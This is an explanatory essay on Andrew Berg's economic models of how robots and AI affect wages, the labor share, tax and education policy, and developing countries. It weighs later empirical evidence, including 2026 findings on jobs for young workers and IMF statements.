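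Autor has since made a different case for optimism. Average pay is labor's share multiplied by output per worker, so pay can rise even as labor's share falls if output grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated in *Resolving the automation paradox* that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They also estimated that the falling labor share had contributed about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

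In the long run this agrees with Berg's benchmark, where wages rise and the labor share falls. The disagreement is about the decades before then, and here Autor and Kausik use a single type of capital, the simplification Berg and his co-authors blamed for earlier economists' optimism. Their estimate is also technically weak because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so its size changes with the units. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars rather than dollars would probably have changed the sign of the estimated effect. They also caution that average wages can rise while inequality worsens and some sectors lose.

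### How easily can robots replace people?

In 2018 Berg and colleagues knew of no statistical estimate of σ2. They adapted figures from Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl's study of information technology, which gave 2.13, but suspected that an estimate based on the past would understate how well future machines could replace people. So they ran the model with values from 2.5 to infinity.

Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, has since estimated the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers directly, at least for industrial robots. He collected prices of Japanese robots and matched them to the American occupations whose tasks the robots perform. Between 1990 and 2007, wages grew more slowly in production and material-moving jobs where robot prices fell further. After allowing for improvements in robot quality, he put the elasticity at around 2 overall, about 3 in production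 and material moving, and close to 1 in other occupations. The journal version, *Elasticity of substitution between robots and workers* (2025), also reports values of up to 3.

This supports Berg's first key assumption. Estimates for ordinary capital seldom exceed 1.5, so robots seem to be a different kind of capital. Whether wages fall is less clear, because the threshold also depends on σ1. With σ1 at 0.5, the threshold is 1.43, and Adachi's overall figure of 2 is well above it. Recent estimates of how easily traditional capital and labor replace each other range from 0.5 to 0.7, and at 0.7 the threshold equals Adachi's figure. If σ1 is 1, the threshold rises to 2.86, and even the σ2 of 2.5 in Berg's benchmark run would not make wages fall.

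*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that AI would lower wages only if the elasticity were higher than the evidence supports. Its threshold is 1 divided by capital's share, which is Berg's formula with σ1 equal to 1. Low-skill workers in Berg's third model are at greater risk because the thresholds there are lower, and an elasticity of 2 would usually be enough to cause a permanent loss.

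Factory robots may also be a poor guide to software that writes reports or answers customers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls the elasticity between AI and workers the pivotal number in its model, and notes that the standard estimates for capital and labor do not measure it. In *Searching for Wage Growth* (2024), Berg, Buffie and colleagues used new empirical estimates to calibrate a later version of the robot model, which they built to compare policies.

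## What has he said since about policy, poorer countries and generative AI?

Robots in Berg's benchmark model create enough extra income to compensate everyone who loses. In much of his later work on the subject, he examines how a government could share that income and how much growth it would give up by doing so.

### Taxing the owners of robots

In their 2016 article, Berg and colleagues called the advantages of a basic income financed by taxes on capital "obvious". A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In the model, workers lose pay while total income rises, and a basic income would replace some of that lost pay. But globalization and new technology had made it easier for capital to escape taxes. They ended the article by asking, "Who will own the robots?" Workers who owned a share of them would receive part of the gains without any new tax.

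In 2018 Berg and his coauthors warned that taxing capital might also slow growth. Wages recover in the model only if capitalists keep investing, and a tax raises the pre-tax return they need. For example, investors who want 6 percent after a 40 percent tax will stop investing once the pre-tax return falls to 10 percent. The economy then has fewer robots, but also fewer of the buildings and conventional machines that make workers productive.

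Berg, Bounader and colleagues simulated this trade-off in *For the Benefit of All* (2021). They added market power to the 2018 model, so that firms can charge a price above cost. The IMF's *Sharing the Gains of Automation* (2021), a summary for general readers, compares four of their policies. Three raise a tax (on capital income, excess profits or robots) and give the money to low-skill workers. The fourth cuts the tax on low-skill wages.

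In the short run, three of the four policies raised output per person a little and reduced inequality a lot. The exception was the tax on capital income, the closest of the four to what Berg had favored in 2016. The robot tax reduced inequality the most, because it slowed the replacement of low-skill workers, but it led to large losses of income in the long run. This result is less encouraging than his cross-country research, which had found that redistribution did little direct harm to growth.

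The tax on excess profits came out best. In US data, firms with more robots per worker charge higher markups, so the team assumed that automation increases market power. A firm with market power keeps its price up by producing less than it would under competition. If automation makes this worse, a tax that discourages automation has a benefit that offsets part of the tax's cost. But the link between robots and markups in the data is only a correlation. If successful firms both buy more robots and charge higher markups, taxing robots would not bring markups down.

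### Tax cuts, infrastructure or education

In January 2024, Berg and four colleagues released *Searching for Wage Growth*, a policy paper on how robots change the effects of cutting corporate taxes, increasing public investment in infrastructure, and increasing public spending on higher education. Berg and colleagues published the journal version in July 2025.

As in parts of the 2018 paper, robots replace only low-skill workers. Berg and colleagues also estimated σ2, the elasticity of substitution between robots and low-skill labor, themselves, using American data for 1967–2020. They used computers, software and communications equipment as a proxy for robots, and routine jobs as a proxy for low-skill labor. The estimate was 2.54 and had been rising since the 1990s. Their best guess for the future was 3.

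The estimate fits the data closely, but two series that both trend over time can fit each other closely without being related. Some of the series, including those behind σ2, failed the standard check for this problem. Berg and colleagues also called their measure a poor stand-in for robots. It leaves out industrial robots and includes equipment that doesn't replace low-skill workers.

Each policy initially costs 1.5 percent of GDP. The tax cut is modeled on the American one of 2017 and lowers the effective rate on corporate profits from 27 to 20 percent. The same money would more than double public spending on higher education, which starts at 1.3 percent of GDP. The table shows the long-run changes, in percent, first in a conventional model where every elasticity is 1 and then with σ2 raised to 3. The return is assumed to be 10 percent on infrastructure and 7 percent on education.

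| Policy | Low-skill wage, conventional | Low-skill wage, robots | Skilled wage, robots | GDP, conventional | GDP, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cut | +4.0 | +2.1 | +5.0 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| Infrastructure | +7.7 | +6.2 | +8.5 | +7.7 | +8.5 |
| Education | +40.6 | +31.0 | −12.0 | +5.4 | +10.0 |

In the conventional model, the tax cut raises GDP by 4 percent, the figure nine prominent economists gave when they defended the 2017 cut in the *Wall Street Journal*. With robots in the model, GDP rises more, but firms put more of the new investment into robots, so low-skill workers get less of the benefit. If the other elasticities are 0.5, which Berg and colleagues consider more realistic than 1, the low-skill wage rises by only 0.3 percent. It falls by 1.2 percent if σ2 is 5.

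Even these gains take a long time. In the run with the lower elasticities and σ2 set to 3, after twenty years the tax cut has raised GDP by 1.75 percent, skilled wages by 3.5 percent and low-skill wages by 0.2 percent.

Infrastructure spending raises overall welfare more than the tax cut in every comparison. Better roads make all workers more productive, and the government invests the whole sum, while the owners of capital spend part of a tax cut on themselves. After twenty years, the GDP gain from infrastructure is 57 percent larger than the gain from the tax cut, but it is still less than 3 percent of GDP.

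Education raises low-skill wages so much because it makes low-skill workers scarce. A quarter of them eventually become skilled, so employers have to pay the rest more. The larger supply of skilled workers lowers the skilled wage, so much of the gain comes at the expense of people who were already skilled. The average wage rises by only 6.1 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for infrastructure. Robots reduce education's effect on low-skill wages but nearly double its effect on GDP, because they take over work that newly skilled people leave behind.

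Education also takes time to work. The model's stock of education wears out by 3 percent a year, and a steady increase in spending builds it up at the same pace. This implies that fewer than half of the extra skilled workers would be trained after twenty years, by which time wages in the 2018 benchmark have already recovered on their own.

Whether education is the best policy overall depends on how much the government cares about the future and the poor. If it gives the poor no extra weight and discounts the future at about 6 percent a year, as private savers in the model do, education comes last or ties for last. In the version with the lower elasticities, education overtakes infrastructure once the government's discount rate falls below about 4.5 percent. British Treasury guidance, which Berg and colleagues cite, implies a rate between 2 and 3.6 percent. Education also usually comes first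 if the government gives extra weight to the incomes of the poor.

Two assumptions make these results more favorable: the government pays for each policy by cutting transfers to capitalists and skilled workers, and those cuts don't affect how much they work or invest. A real government would probably need some of the taxes that Berg's 2021 paper found costly.

The more doubtful assumption is that colleges will keep producing people whose work robots complement. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this doubt, since their figure for the return on education is based on past data. They report that the case for education remains strong even if its return is only 30 to 40 percent of infrastructure's, provided the government cares a little about the poor. That result allows for colleges producing fewer useful graduates than expected, but not for technology that can do graduates' work. If that happened,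 the extra spending would move people from one threatened group into another.

### Falling behind

Berg's work on robots had dealt mainly with the United States, though the 2016 article suggested that robots might lower relative wages in developing economies. Alonso, Berg and colleagues studied this possibility in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), using a model of one advanced and one developing country. Both produce goods with labor, traditional capital and robots, but the advanced country is more productive overall, so its wages are higher. They model the AI revolution as an increase in robot productivity in both countries. Three of Berg's co-authors summarized the results in the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020), which describes three ways the developing country can fall behind.

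The first comes from the difference in wages. A robot that costs as much as three workers in an advanced country may cost as much as twelve in a poorer one, so the advanced country uses more robots to begin with and has more to gain when they improve.

The break-even equation from the 2018 model shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose wages in the developing country are a quarter of those in the advanced one and robots cost the same in both. With σ2 at 2.5, robots account for about 0.8 percent of the cost of work in the developing country and 6.2 percent in the advanced one. If robots become three times as productive, output eventually rises by about 6 percent in the developing country and 71 percent in the advanced one, so neither country ends up poorer but the gap between them is much wider.

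The second is investment. Better robots raise the return on robots and the buildings they work in, and more so where firms already use many robots. If capital can cross borders, investors move it to the advanced country. Alonso and colleagues describe this as capital going "uphill", because economists usually expect it to flow from rich countries, which have plenty, to poor ones. As a result, the developing country's GDP falls for a time.

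This seems more likely to hurt middle-income countries than the poorest ones, which have little foreign private investment to lose. But savers in the poorest countries could still send their own money abroad.

The third is trade, the only one that can leave the developing country permanently worse off. In a longer version of the model, robots replace only low-skill labor. The developing country has more of that labor and exports the goods that use it. Robots make those goods cheaper, so the country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) worsen. Lower export prices also discourage investment, and GDP may never return to its old level.

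The practical advice was for developing countries to raise productivity and improve workers' skills. This is sensible, but many have been trying for decades, and the model gives them a reason to hurry rather than a new method. The worry has since spread beyond the IMF. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) makes the same comparison with the nineteenth century, when industrialization split the world into rich and poor countries.

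### Who loses from generative AI?

All of these models assume that machines replace the less skilled. Berg and colleagues had become less sure of this by their December 2023 article, *Technology's Bifurcated Bite*. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images, had arrived much sooner than specialists expected. In 2019, experts surveyed by McKinsey expected computers to write as well as the top quarter of humans by 2050, but they had since moved the date up to 2024.

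The article cites studies that gave some people generative AI for writing, legal analysis or programming and compared them with people who worked without it. The users became much more productive, and the least skilled gained the most. In the 2018 model, by contrast, skilled workers become more valuable when the machines improve and low-skill workers less so. If AI gives a beginner much of what an expert knows, the expert's pay may suffer instead. Berg and colleagues asked whether this might reverse some wage inequality.

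These studies don't settle who gains, however, because they measure what people produce in jobs they already have. A company whose beginners can do twice as much might hire more of them, or might need only half as many. Beginners' pay depends on which happens across the whole economy. Berg tries to work that out with his models, and an experiment inside one company cannot show it.

The article raised the same doubt about poorer countries. Generative AI might give them an always-available tutor and programming assistant, or they might fall further behind because they lack data and expertise. The 2020 paper's third channel looks especially uncertain, because it depends on robots replacing low-skill labor. The first two channels could operate even if AI replaced mostly skilled workers, as long as firms in rich countries had more reason to use it than firms in poorer ones.

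Berg and his co-authors were more definite that market power would worsen inequality, whichever workers AI replaces. Leading AI systems are expensive to develop and require data that only a few firms have. Berg and his co-authors named Alphabet and Microsoft as dominant at the time. As such firms rent their systems to other industries, more of the national income goes to them and less to workers. They can also buy up competitors, influence regulation, and steer research toward products that replace workers without adding much to output. Market power also strengthens the argument for taxing excess profits, though the article proposes no particular tax.

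The episode description for Vaziri and Berg's podcast includes the 2016 question about ownership, now applied to AI, and the older view that real wages fall when machines replace workers.

The article says only that the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI capable of any human intellectual effort, adds more uncertainty. Berg's own model covers the extreme case in which such systems could do all paid work, including physical work, and firms could always buy more of them. They would then be perfect substitutes for workers, as in his economic singularity, and wages would stay permanently low while output kept growing. If they could do only intellectual work, people with hands-on skills would be the "skilled" workers in his sense.

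Berg has published little on the subject since. The 2024 policy paper notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may affect workers differently from the robots it studies, but doesn't model the difference. As of December 2025, the journal version of that paper was the newest item on RePEc's list of his work.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

The clearest effect on jobs so far is on young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This seems at odds with the hope that generative AI would mainly help beginners, although both can be true if companies get more from the beginners they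 have and hire fewer new ones.

Berg's model assumes full employment, so a fall in demand for workers lowers pay rather than the number of jobs. Employment would stay high even in his worst case, where the low-skill wage drops by half, so the lack of widespread job losses isn't evidence against the model. A shortage of jobs for young people in a few occupations doesn't confirm it either, since people in the model who leave one kind of work find another.

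A better test is whether the real wages of easily replaced workers fall while output rises. Early evidence does not fit the model well on this point. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the same three economists found that the adjustment for young workers had come mainly through employment, with little difference in pay. Employers seem to have responded to AI by hiring fewer people. If that continues, Berg's model, which assumes flexible wages, will miss much of the harm, at least in the short run. The finding is weaker evidence against his long-run results, because wages have more time to adjust over twenty years.

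The labor share is a weaker test. Berg's model predicts that it will fall, but an increase in market power would also lower it, with or without robots. Nor would a fall show that workers were worse off, because in his benchmark the labor share ends up lower and the wage higher.

The IMF's leadership has become more worried about AI and jobs. In Bangkok on 12 October 2026, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI "a slow-moving tsunami" and warned that it could tilt the economy from labor toward capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Three days later, she wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that there was still "no apparent impact on the job market" overall. But she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI.

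She said AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth for a decade. The risks she listed included lower labor income, greater inequality and a smaller tax base. A smaller tax base would make many of the remedies above harder to pay for, since governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. She recommended training, unemployment insurance, and taxes that neither favor nor impede automation too much.

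These are the IMF's positions. They overlap with Berg's research on capital, labor and inequality, but that is not evidence that he shaped them. On the concentration of the AI industry, Georgieva worried mainly that losses at a few heavily indebted firms could spread through the financial system, whereas Berg and his co-authors were concerned with who receives the profits.
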